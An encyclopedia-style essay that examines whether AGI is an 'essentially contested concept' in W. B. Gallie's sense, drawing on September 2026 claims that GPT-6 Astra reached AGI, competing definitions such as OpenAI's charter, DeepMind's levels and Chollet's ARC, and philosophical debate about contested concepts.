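# AGI as an Essentially Contested Concept in Policy and Forecasting

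## What is the dispute over AGI about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability, as opposed to programs that do one thing, such as play chess. Several of the largest AI companies say their goal is to build it. But researchers, executives and governments have never agreed on how broad the ability has to be, which humans to compare it with, or how to measure it. So people who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether a particular system is AGI.

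The dispute over AGI was very public in September 2026. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Brockman's claim was softer than most of the headlines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays a Washington Post report that he thought "we're there" but left it "up to the reader to decide". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, points out that the company did not officially call Astra AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an exchange from the technology site The New Stack in which a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that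 no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he did not offer his own definition of AGI but guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The post named no benchmark (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang had made a similar announcement in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said yes, and added that the test did not require the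 company to stay that valuable. In the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). On an earnings call in late August, less than two weeks before his post on X, he described the whole milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

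The AGI Society, a scholarly body for AGI research, reviewed both men's September statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It concluded that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

Critics raised different objections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That is a good reason to discount Huang's testimony, but it is not evidence about Astra. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, addressed the model itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he doubted that Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities" and expected testers to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and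 Astra cannot, which anyone can check. However, neither Brockman nor Huang had claimed that Astra matched all human capabilities.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. That reason better supports the conclusion that nobody can tell whether it has. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg flatly that Astra has not achieved AGI, judging by the standard of a well-educated adult. As an example, he described spending three hours of a weekend supervising an AI while it moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. That AI was GPT-5.6, an earlier model, so the example is weak evidence about Astra.

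### Where the word came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a little-noticed 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. His subject was fully automated military production and operations, according to Wiktionary's entry for *artificial general intelligence*.

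The same term was independently proposed again a few years later. Ben Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and others were preparing a book about machines that could handle a wide range of problems, and they wanted a name to distinguish these machines from the single-task programs then in fashion. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI". Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the phrase but soon found it better than the alternatives, and that he heard about Gubrud only years later. Wiktionary dates the term's spread to around 2002.

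It was a banner as much as a description. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that its early users thought the field had lost sight of its original aim while it celebrated machines such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it differently, as a put-down of everybody whose research had narrower goals. (Some of that narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the broader kind along.)

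The book loosely defined AGI as having a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Kahn asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count. The vagueness hardly mattered to a small group of researchers who mainly wanted to say what they were not doing.

The dispute began to matter once companies adopted the term. Legg put it on the front page of the first business plan for DeepMind, the laboratory he founded with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. OpenAI, founded five years later, adopted the same goal and published a charter with its own definition in 2018. Since then, the popular meaning has gradually shifted toward more capable AI. In Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people now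 use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others, he says, are asking whether the machine is conscious.

### The main kinds of definition

The oldest approach is to list tasks the machine must be able to do. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and have a fight. The "coffee test", which people often credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, list ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Physical tasks have tended to disappear from such lists over the years. Mitchell argues that this happened because robots remained bad at handling objects, and AGI came to mean whatever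 a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A machine meets this standard if it could take over the work, however it does it. Johnson objects that the definition builds in a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also used a vaguer formula, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which Johnson criticises for not specifying which humans or what the systems must be smarter at.

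In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale with six levels of performance, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", that separates narrow systems from general ones. A scale like this measures how far a system has progressed, without setting a single point at which AGI arrives.

Other researchers start from psychology. They divide human cognition into faculties such as memory, reasoning and attention, test a machine on each, and compare the results with a person's. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg suggested that AGI should at least match the median adult on all of the group's ten faculties, so that strong mathematics could not make up for a poor memory.

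François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, thinks all of this puts too much weight on what a system already knows. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so his puzzles have rules that the test-taker has to work out on the spot.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model might master an unfamiliar video game in fewer moves than most people need, but remember nothing about the game the next day. It would do very well by Chollet's standard. It would not be AGI by the DeepMind group's standard, because memory is one of the ten faculties and the model's memory is worse than an ordinary adult's. By the charter's standard, the answer would depend on how much paid work requires memory. These verdicts can differ even when no one is mistaken about the model. The example is plausible. According to the AGI Society,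 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, which is interactive. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, nevertheless said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

### Three disagreements under one name

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may disagree about what the system can do, what the term means, or what should happen if the term applies. Evidence that helps with one of these questions can be useless for the others.

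Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old is part of the dispute over what AI can do. Such disputes can be hard to settle in practice. For example, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and people can disagree about which score reflects the model's real ability. Still, more testing tends to narrow disagreements of this kind.

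More testing does much less to settle a dispute over meaning than one over facts. Musser's article gives an example. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first and would learn far more from far less. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. The three may also disagree about some facts, such as how creative these systems are. But it seems quite possible that they could accept every number in the same set of test results and still reach three different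 conclusions about AGI.

Similarly, in the Stratechery interview, the interviewer and Brockman agreed about how current models work. Both assumed that the models remember things largely by writing notes to themselves. The interviewer wondered whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman thought that where the memory sits is a detail, as long as the system as a whole can learn and adapt.

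People often combine an argument about what AI systems can do with one about what "AGI" means. Replying to earlier announcements of AGI, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they say has historically been central to the idea of AGI. Their objection combines a factual claim, that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a system performs outside the test, with a claim about the word, that it has always meant flexibility. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, as Agüera y Arcas perhaps would.

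The remaining question is what should follow. A person can believe that Astra is AGI and that little changes as a result. Huang took roughly this attitude on the August earnings call, where he emphasized that AI had become productive and profitable. Another person can deny that Astra is AGI and still want it tightly controlled. OpenAI did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI to restrict the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It imposed the restriction after concluding that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework.

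Halperin's main argument shows how easily a consequence of AGI can be mistaken for a criterion. He reasons that if AGI were coming, investors would expect much faster growth, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. The heads of the leading laboratories talk about growth of 5% or 10% or more, which would put real rates near 10%, and rates are not that high. This seems a reasonable test of whether investors expect explosive economic growth, but it bears on AGI only if AGI means something that causes such growth. A machine with every faculty of a well-educated adult might spread slowly through the economy because of regulation or habit, and interest rates would barely change.

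### Why the meaning matters in practice

Speakers can't simply state their own definitions of AGI and move on, because money has depended on the term for years. Musser credits it with steering trillions of dollars of investment. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI long gave it rights to OpenAI's models only until AGI was reached, so the definition had financial consequences. Brockman could leave the question to readers in September partly because that arrangement had ended and no payment depended on their answer.

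Legal duties raise the same difficulty. Some government strategies and policies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell warns that a different definition could change how officials apply them. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition in use. A rule that used the charter's definition might not cover a system that Agüera y Arcas would have called AGI years ago.

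According to TechSpot, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank both predicted AGI by 2030. If Brockman is right about Astra, that prediction came true years early, but it is still open if Walsh is right. Altman has lately called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and in 2024 he told an interviewer that he and the interviewer would probably not agree on the month, or even the year, in which it arrived.

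## What is an essentially contested concept?

Two people can know the same facts about a country's elections, courts and living standards and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, or look at the same canvas and disagree about whether it is art. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain why some of these arguments never end, and his explanation may also apply to arguments about AGI.

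Gallie began with two disagreements about a painting. If one person says that it was painted in oils and another says tempera, they disagree, but both know what would make the statement true. If one calls it a work of art and the other won't, they may agree about the paint, the date and the artist, and disagree only about the proper use of the words "work of art". Gallie thought that a philosopher might discover a meaning that both would accept, propose one that they might adopt to end the quarrel, or explain why the quarrel has to continue, which is what he set out to do.

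Gallie defined essentially contested concepts as those whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses" among the people who use them. He thought that some endless disputes are "perfectly genuine", in that no argument can settle them, yet each side has respectable arguments and evidence. Most people put endless practical disputes down to a clash of interests or tastes and treat the arguments on each side as rationalisation, and Gallie agreed that this is usually wise.

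### The champions

Gallie explained the idea with an invented sport, similar to skittles, in which players only bowl at a set of objects. Each team has its own style, relying mainly on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, though none can ignore the other qualities completely. The sport has no points, referees or fixed season, and the champions are the team that plays best.

Every team has a core of loyal supporters, as well as floating supporters who switch to a team because it plays well or because its loyal fans are loud and persuasive. At any moment one team has the biggest and noisiest following, and everybody may admit that it is "the effective champions". The other fans still call their own teams the champions, perhaps with a qualification such as "the true champions" or "morally the champions". They do this because they believe their team plays best, not merely to end up in the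 majority. So the teams compete both for the title and over what a team should have to do to earn it.

### The seven conditions

An essentially contested concept has to be *appraisive*, meaning that anyone who applies it credits something with a valued achievement, as a fan does by calling a team the champions. Gallie thought that "democracy" had become the main term of political praise over the previous 150 years, so that the primary question about any major policy, efficiency and security aside, was whether it was democratic. He wrote only about praise, and the political theorist Michael Freeden later objected that people contest terms of condemnation too. "Terrorism" and "genocide" seem to be examples.

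The achievement must also be *internally complex*, meaning it has several parts but people value it as a whole. And it must be *variously describable*, meaning people can rank the importance of its parts differently, and no ranking is absurd or contradictory at the outset. The number of rival descriptions can be small. Gallie found only two for social justice, one based on rewarding merit and the other on giving everyone who cooperates the means to a worthwhile life.

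Gallie described three views of democracy. Some people think it is primarily the power of a majority of citizens to choose and remove governments. Others stress the equal chance of all citizens, whatever their race, creed or sex, to reach positions of leadership. Still others stress citizens' continuous participation in political life at every level.

An obvious objection to this list is that the power to remove a government is a requirement of democracy, not just one feature to weigh against others. Gallie thought this common Western view was confused. He argued that a government might respond to popular opinion even without secret ballots and competing parties, if its society had a great deal of equality and participation. He said the Western view reflects an important truth about how democracy became established in the West, but not a universal truth about democracy. Many readers will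 object to this, especially as Gallie had in mind governments that called themselves democratic while refusing to hold free elections. But his condition doesn't depend on this argument, because people who agree that free elections are indispensable still disagree about how much the other features matter.

The achievement must also be *open*, meaning that it can change considerably as circumstances change, in ways nobody can predict or prescribe. If the fast team has to play on a slow alley, its fans may praise it for showing what speed can do "when everything seems against it". The standards for democracy have also changed. In the later nineteenth century, people commonly called a country a democracy even if it denied women the vote and required voters to own property.

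Gallie sketched an argument that an essentially contested concept must be evaluative, complex, variously describable and open. If people are merely describing complicated facts that they could classify in several ways, it would be absurd to argue over the classifications without some special reason to prefer one. If they are describing an achievement, they have a reason to argue, because how they rank its parts affects what they admire and try to bring about. Experience might still end the dispute if one description eventually persuaded everybody. Openness prevents this, since future conditions may reveal merits in a version of the achievement that looks inferior today. The weak point is the link to value, because Gallie suspected but did not show that no purely descriptive concept could be complex, variously describable and open in his sense.

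Gallie's next condition requires each party to *recognise that others contest its use* of the concept and to have some appreciation of the criteria they apply. Using such a concept means using it "both aggressively and defensively". Fans of the fast team, for example, know that other fans value direction, and they defend their own preference for speed.

Gallie then raised a serious objection to his own account. Every condition so far could hold for a muddled word that covers two separate ideas. The fans may be mistaken in thinking that the teams all play the same game. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another is trying to bowl straight, they have different aims, and once everyone sees this there is nothing left to argue about.

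Gallie added two more conditions to tell the cases apart. One is that all the rival uses must derive from an *original exemplar* whose authority every side acknowledges. In the sport, this might be a famous early team or succession of teams whose play everyone regards as "the way the game is to be played". The rival teams developed their styles by imitating and adapting that play, but some focused mainly on its speed and others mainly on its accuracy. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality. Gallie admitted that this tradition is vague, but he thought it was influential and pointed to the many different movements that claimed inspiration from the French Revolution.

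Finally, it must be plausible that *competition between the rival uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement* as well as circumstances allow. The fast team could hardly have become so fast without trying to win over the accurate team's fans. Gallie was much less sure about democracy. He wondered whether the contest was more likely to "fan the flames of conflict" between nations, and declined to predict. By his own account, his best-known example does not clearly meet his last condition. He also said that none of his real examples fits the list perfectly, though the idea of a Christian life comes closest.

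### What "essentially" adds

Writers soon began using the phrase more loosely than Gallie's conditions allow. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron searched American law reviews and found writers applying it to dozens of concepts, including bankruptcy, motherhood, boycotts and "textuality". Many seemed to mean only that people argued about the subject a lot and showed no sign of stopping. Waldron points out in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* that Gallie used "essentially" to place the disagreement at the core of the concept, not just as a stronger word for "very".

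Waldron contrasts essential contestability with vagueness. Some things are clearly blue and some clearly green, and people hesitate over the shades in between. A dispute about whether Malaysia is a democracy might be like that. But people also disagree about the United States. Some consider it a model democracy, so if it doesn't qualify, nothing does. Others deny that it is a good model, because of its low turnout, its judges' power to strike down laws, and how little real power its worst-off citizens have. Drawing a sharper line through the doubtful cases would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about which cases are clear.

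An essentially contested concept also differs from a question that happens to remain open. Two art historians might argue all their lives about whether Rembrandt painted a certain portrait because the records have burned, but they still know what sort of evidence would settle the matter. Gallie drew a similar contrast with science, where researchers share general methods for choosing between hypotheses and most theories eventually suffer what he called a "judicial knock-out". No such method exists for deciding who the champions are. The age of a dispute, or the anger in it, is therefore weak evidence of whether it is essential.

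The parties to such a dispute aren't necessarily ignorant or confused. If two people are arguing about a "bank" and one means a river bank, the argument stops as soon as they notice. Gallie observed that people who argue about democracy don't stop when somebody points out that they use the word for different purposes. Each party replies that its own use is the proper one, or the only important one. Whether the argument continues after the difference is pointed out is a useful but imperfect test of an essentially contested concept, because people can also be stubborn or have something to gain from a definition. Waldron warns that theorists can use the label to avoid answering their critics. In his view, anyone who uses it must argue that the dispute improves people's understanding of the value at stake. He adds that some statements about democracy are still plainly false, such as the claim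 that a private event in one person's life can be democratic.

### What makes it one concept?

Gallie needed the exemplar to show that the parties are arguing about the same thing, and critics have attacked it more than almost anything else in the paper. Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu (2006) review the objections in *Essentially contested concepts*. Ernest Gellner complained that Gallie wrote as if each concept had a perfectly definite and uncontested version in some Platonic heaven. Freeden argued that an exemplar assumes a correct position from which later users have departed, and so assumes the agreement that Gallie denied. A defender could reply that the exemplar is itself complex and open to interpretation, but then it isn't obvious why all the parties should accept its authority, or how it keeps them arguing about the same thing.

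In Gallie's own example, fans can agree that an early team was great without agreeing about what made it great. The philosopher Simon Evnine develops this idea by treating the exemplar as a stage in a tradition and the parties as rival claimants to be its heirs, who can agree on the exemplar while disputing who its heirs are. Pennanen discusses this reading in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* and mentions the conflict between Sunni and Shia Muslims over who the true successors are. However, on Evnine's account a tradition makes a contest very likely but not inevitable, which is a weaker claim than Gallie's.

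Waldron suggests that some contested concepts have no exemplar, only a shared problem. For about 2,500 years people have asked how a society could be ruled by laws instead of by the individuals who make and enforce them. Waldron calls "the rule of law" a "solution-concept" because it names whatever would solve that problem. Some people propose strict written rules, others the separation of powers or a body of common law that no legislator designed. A solution-concept seems a better fit than Gallie's exemplar for any idea that people pursue before they agree on an instance of it.

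Another popular answer is to distinguish a concept from its conceptions. The concept is the general idea the parties share, and a conception is one account of what it requires. John Rawls used the distinction in *A Theory of Justice*. He held that people with opposed views of justice can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules properly balance competing claims to the advantages of social life. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Brun explains in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* that the distinction between concept and conceptions is attractive because it shows how people can disagree about justice without talking past each other.

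The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated the difference between a concept and a conception with a father who tells his children not to treat people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he has never thought about. He is also ready to learn from them that something he considered fair was unfair. He has appealed to the concept of fairness and left them to work out a conception. If he had told them to decide every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have laid down a conception himself. Anyone who writes rules for other people to apply has to choose between these two kinds of instruction.

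The distinction between a shared concept and different conceptions of it works less well when people also disagree about the concept. The philosopher Christine Swanton showed this for freedom. Some theorists treat freedom simply as a property of a person, others say a person is always free *from* something, and others say a person is always free from something *to do* something. They don't share even the outline of a definition. Brun adds that a shared general idea can hide a misunderstanding. If one theorist means direct democracy and another means representative democracy, both may accept the same broad statement about democracy while discussing different things. People may also discover the shared concept only after working out several conceptions in detail.

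Bosworth, in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?*, goes further, arguing that every attempt to find a single thing that unites the conceptions backfires. That may be right, but rivals probably need less in common than this to have a real disagreement. Brun thinks it could be enough to agree on some clear cases, such as that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not, or on a few necessary conditions. He proposes that rival theorists need a common starting point in ordinary usage, from which they can develop quite different concepts. This requirement is more modest and more plausible than a fixed core. It also means that sharing a concept is a matter of degree, so a dispute can be partly genuine and partly verbal.

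### Can anyone be right?

The political philosopher John Gray doubted that it makes sense to speak of "a contest which cannot by its nature be won or lost". People who argue about democracy usually think that they are right and their opponents are wrong. They might have to give this up if they accepted Gallie's thesis. Gray thought that a strong version of the thesis leads to sceptical nihilism. The political theorist Barry Clarke feared that it would make any eccentric use of a word as valid as any other use.

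Gallie anticipated this charge and answered it with another example about the fans. A supporter of a team whose style lies midway between two others is already wavering. Then the fast team gives a performance that makes him see more fully what he had always admired in the original exemplar, and he changes sides. The same performance unsettles some of his friends, who stay with their team but now expect it to respond. Fans of a team with a less similar style at least take notice. So an argument can have force for people it does not convert. The supporter's change of mind can also be reasonable, given what he knew and valued beforehand, even though no general principle shows that everyone should follow him.

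This is a good answer to the charge that the disputes are irrational, but it mainly explains how a reasonable person near the border between two groups can change sides. It explains much less about people who start far apart. Gallie conceded that the reasons one group prefers speed and another prefers direction may be only psychological or historical, with no logical justification.

Gallie states that nobody can set up one use of an essentially contested concept as "the correct or standard use". Gray and Clarke are right to object if he meant that no use is better than any other. But he may have meant only that nobody can prove a use correct to the satisfaction of every competent person. That doesn't imply relativism, because someone can have good reasons for a view and still expect never to convince everybody. Gallie needs only this weaker claim to explain why the disputes last. Swanton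 also held that some conceptions are better than others even though people contest them.

Waldron's reply to Gray is mostly about the motive for arguing. He says that philosophers who see no point in an argument they can't win should "get over it". They can't expect their opponents to concede, but they can hope that their contribution will improve the debate.

### Is it the concept or the people who use it?

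In the 1970s the sociologist Steven Lukes claimed that power is an essentially contested concept. K. I. Macdonald replied that people argue about power because they have different values and perspectives, not because of anything in the concept itself. In *Eccentrically Contested Concepts* (1979), Clarke responded to their exchange by distinguishing the claim that a concept is contested, meaning that people argue about it, from the claim that it is contestable, meaning that some feature of the concept generates disputes. The second claim is much harder to show than the first, which anyone can check by seeing whether people are arguing.

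Later writers have tended to explain such disputes by how people use concepts. *What Do We Mean by Democracy?* accepts that disputes over democracy appear endless but traces them to political practices rather than to the concept. Pennanen notes that several of Gallie's conditions, including the exemplar and the mutual recognition of rivals, concern how people use a word more than what it means. In Pennanen's view, such concepts remain open to dispute because people use them to persuade one another about what to do, and people can always question what they should do.

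Waldron even drops the requirement that users know about the dispute. During the fight over Florida's votes in the 2000 presidential election, the state's chief election official, Katherine Harris, certified George W. Bush's victory and announced that the true victor was the rule of law. James Baker, on Bush's side, said the rule of law must prevail "and the lawyers must go home". A newspaper columnist thought the rule of law meant going to court. Hardly any of them seemed aware that the idea had several well-developed and incompatible versions. Waldron suggests their quarrel may have improved public understanding anyway, but he doesn't measure this.

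If a concept itself generated the dispute, the dispute would last as long as the concept did, but if the dispute comes from how people use the concept, it could fade when less depends on the word or intensify when more does. The history of democracy supports the second view. Educated people in the West often treated democracy as a bad thing in the nineteenth century, and they began to fight over the word only when most of them wanted to claim it. Still, the concept matters too, since it would be hard to start a lasting argument of this kind over "tempera", a type of paint.

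Collier and colleagues avoid much of the trouble by reading Gallie more loosely. They treat his list as a framework for studying arguments about words, not as a hypothesis that is either right or wrong. On their reading, a concept may meet only some of the conditions. It may have many exemplars instead of one, carry blame instead of praise, and have users who ignore their rivals. They judge the framework by whether it helps someone understand a particular dispute. This makes Gallie easier to apply to real politics, where few concepts meet all seven conditions. But it also makes it harder to show that a concept is *not* essentially contested, because failing a condition no longer rules the concept out. Anyone who relies on the loose reading should therefore be slow to conclude that a dispute can never end.

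### Fixing a meaning for a purpose

Gallie thought that people would argue differently if they recognised that a concept was essentially contested. They would expect always to have opponents, and would see that the opposing uses have "permanent potential critical value" for their own. A fan of the fast team, for example, would stop regarding the accurate team's supporters as lunatics and start using their complaints to see what judging by speed leaves out. Gallie hoped that this would raise the quality of the arguments.

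Gallie also warned that people who lose hope of converting their opponents might decide to silence them instead. He replied that reasonable people don't need the promise of total victory to keep reasoning, and that turning to force would have no logical justification. This is true, but it won't reassure anyone worried about how people actually behave.

People who dispute a concept can still agree on a meaning for a limited purpose. Suppose a promoter in Gallie's sport announces that a cup will go to the team that knocks down the most pins by Saturday evening. Everyone can then tell who has won the cup, and fans of the fast team can accept the result while still insisting that their team played better. The promoter would be wrong only if she claimed that the pin count also settled the argument over who the champions are.

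According to Pennanen, Gallie allowed in a later book (1964) that people might reach temporary agreement for practical reasons. Collier and colleagues describe two similar ideas. One is the philosopher Norman Care's "practical closure", in which people settle a contested question for a time because they could not otherwise answer basic questions about their institutions. The other is Freeden's "decontestation", which means giving a term a stable meaning within some framework. Freeden points out that people do this constantly when they make political decisions. A court that applies a statute, or a researcher who scores countries for democracy, can hardly avoid doing so.

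The choice of a working definition is not neutral. A promoter who awards a cup by counting pins favors teams that bowl straight over teams that bowl beautifully. The losing teams can reasonably ask why she wants to award a cup at all, and whether pins are a good measure for that purpose. They can also ask when she will review the rule, because the game is open to change, and by next year someone may have invented a way of bowling that knocks down every pin but that nobody would call good play.

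## Does AGI fit that description?

AGI meets most of Gallie's conditions fairly easily, but the last two, a shared exemplar and useful competition, are harder to meet. Gallie thought these two justify continuing to use a contested concept. A word that met only the first five could still be "radically confused", and the people arguing over it might do better to replace it with two or three clearer words.

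| Condition | Does AGI meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisive | Mostly | People who fear AGI still credit it with a great deal |
| Internally complex | Yes | It combines many abilities, and "general" refers to having them together |
| Variously describable | Yes | Earning power, breadth and speed of learning can each come first |
| Open | Yes | Machines have developed in ways that upset earlier definitions |
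| Users recognise their rivals | Among specialists | Many other people assume that everybody means the same thing |
| Shared exemplar | Doubtful | Nobody can point to an agreed AGI, and the human mind is an awkward substitute |
| Competition improves the achievement | Unproven | Rival tests may have helped, but rival announcements probably haven't |

Complexity and rival descriptions are the easiest conditions to check. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of AGI by the choices behind them, such as whether only paid work counts, whether the machine needs a body, and whether it must think as people do or merely get the same results. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would give a machine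 $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within several months. Neither test is absurd, but a machine that learned like a child and earned no money would fail both.

Performing well, remembering and learning quickly are all parts of what people ordinarily call intelligence, so it seems at least as natural to say that each definition puts a different part first as to say that the definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026) takes the second view in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which compares DeepMind's levels, the test battery of Hendrycks and his colleagues, and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, and concludes that they are "three quantities", not three estimates of one. On that view, the definitions describe three separate achievements that share the name AGI, unlike Gallie's example of a single sport.

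As for openness, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, points out that people could once imagine AI progressing smoothly from mouse to chimp to human. A machine would then have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, AI became very good at some things while staying poor at others, so a machine could meet some definitions without meeting the rest. Toner also finds that people often treat AGI as a single clear thing until someone presses them for a definition. This counts against AGI meeting the condition that users recognise their rivals, although the specialists who write definitions plainly do.

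### Can people fear AGI and still praise it?

"Democracy" is nearly always a compliment, but "AGI" often isn't, because many of the people who use the word are warning others about it. In its 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI wrote that the possible benefit of human-level AI to society was hard to fathom and that the possible damage was "equally hard to imagine". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes this line and argues that enthusiasts and people who fear extinction reinforce the same vision of AI with supreme capabilities. The institute means this as a criticism of both groups, but it also helps the case that AGI is appraisive, because people can credit a machine with an extraordinary ability without being glad that it exists.

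Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the fullest case. They argue that intelligence is a *thick* concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, like "health" or "well-being". Its meaning covers both which behavior counts as intelligent and which behavior is desirable. They also argue that anyone who defines or measures a thick concept has to make value judgements about where its boundaries lie. AGI inherits this feature from intelligence. It also raises a second question of value, because people are trying to build AGI and people disagree about which technologies are worth building.

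The best evidence for those who say AGI fits the description comes from researchers who set out to avoid value judgements. Morris's team at DeepMind said it wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Yet the team rejected purely economic definitions, arguing that people also value other things, even if some are harder to measure. That choice would be odd if the team only wanted to make communication easier. The team also left physical tasks out of its framework, although testing whether a robot can make coffee is no harder than running many tests of mental ability.

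This shows that values guide the choice of a definition, which is a weaker claim than that "AGI" is a word of praise. Legislators rely on their values when they set the age of adulthood, but calling someone a legal adult is not a compliment. "AGI" is appraisive only if people's admiration for intelligence carries over to the technical term, as it often seems to. For example, when Walsh predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, the comparison also belittled Astra.

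Gallie's argument may not depend on praise. It requires that people have a reason to fight over a classification, and fear gives them one just as well as admiration does. People who fear machines acting on their own will define AGI mainly by autonomy, and people who fear unemployment will define it mainly by the ability to do paid work. AGI therefore meets the condition, at least in Freeden's broader form, which covers condemnation as well as praise.

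### What could the exemplar be?

In Gallie's sport example, the exemplar is a famous early team that all the fans can admire. There is no early AGI to serve as an exemplar, so the two plausible candidates are the human mind and the original aim of AI research.

People on opposite sides appeal to the human mind. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that AGI has arrived by reasonable standards. They say people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide. Bach, who thinks language models learn too inefficiently to count, can also appeal to people, since children learn to talk from far less language than the models need. Chen and his colleagues emphasise what people can do, while Bach emphasises how little they need in order to learn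 it. This is close to Gallie's picture of one team copying the exemplar's speed and another copying its accuracy.

But some participants reject this exemplar. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks human minds are the wrong model of generality. Even some people who measure machines against humans don't treat humans as an exemplar in Gallie's sense. A company that wants its machines to outperform workers at economically valuable tasks regards the workers as competition, and its machines need not imitate them.

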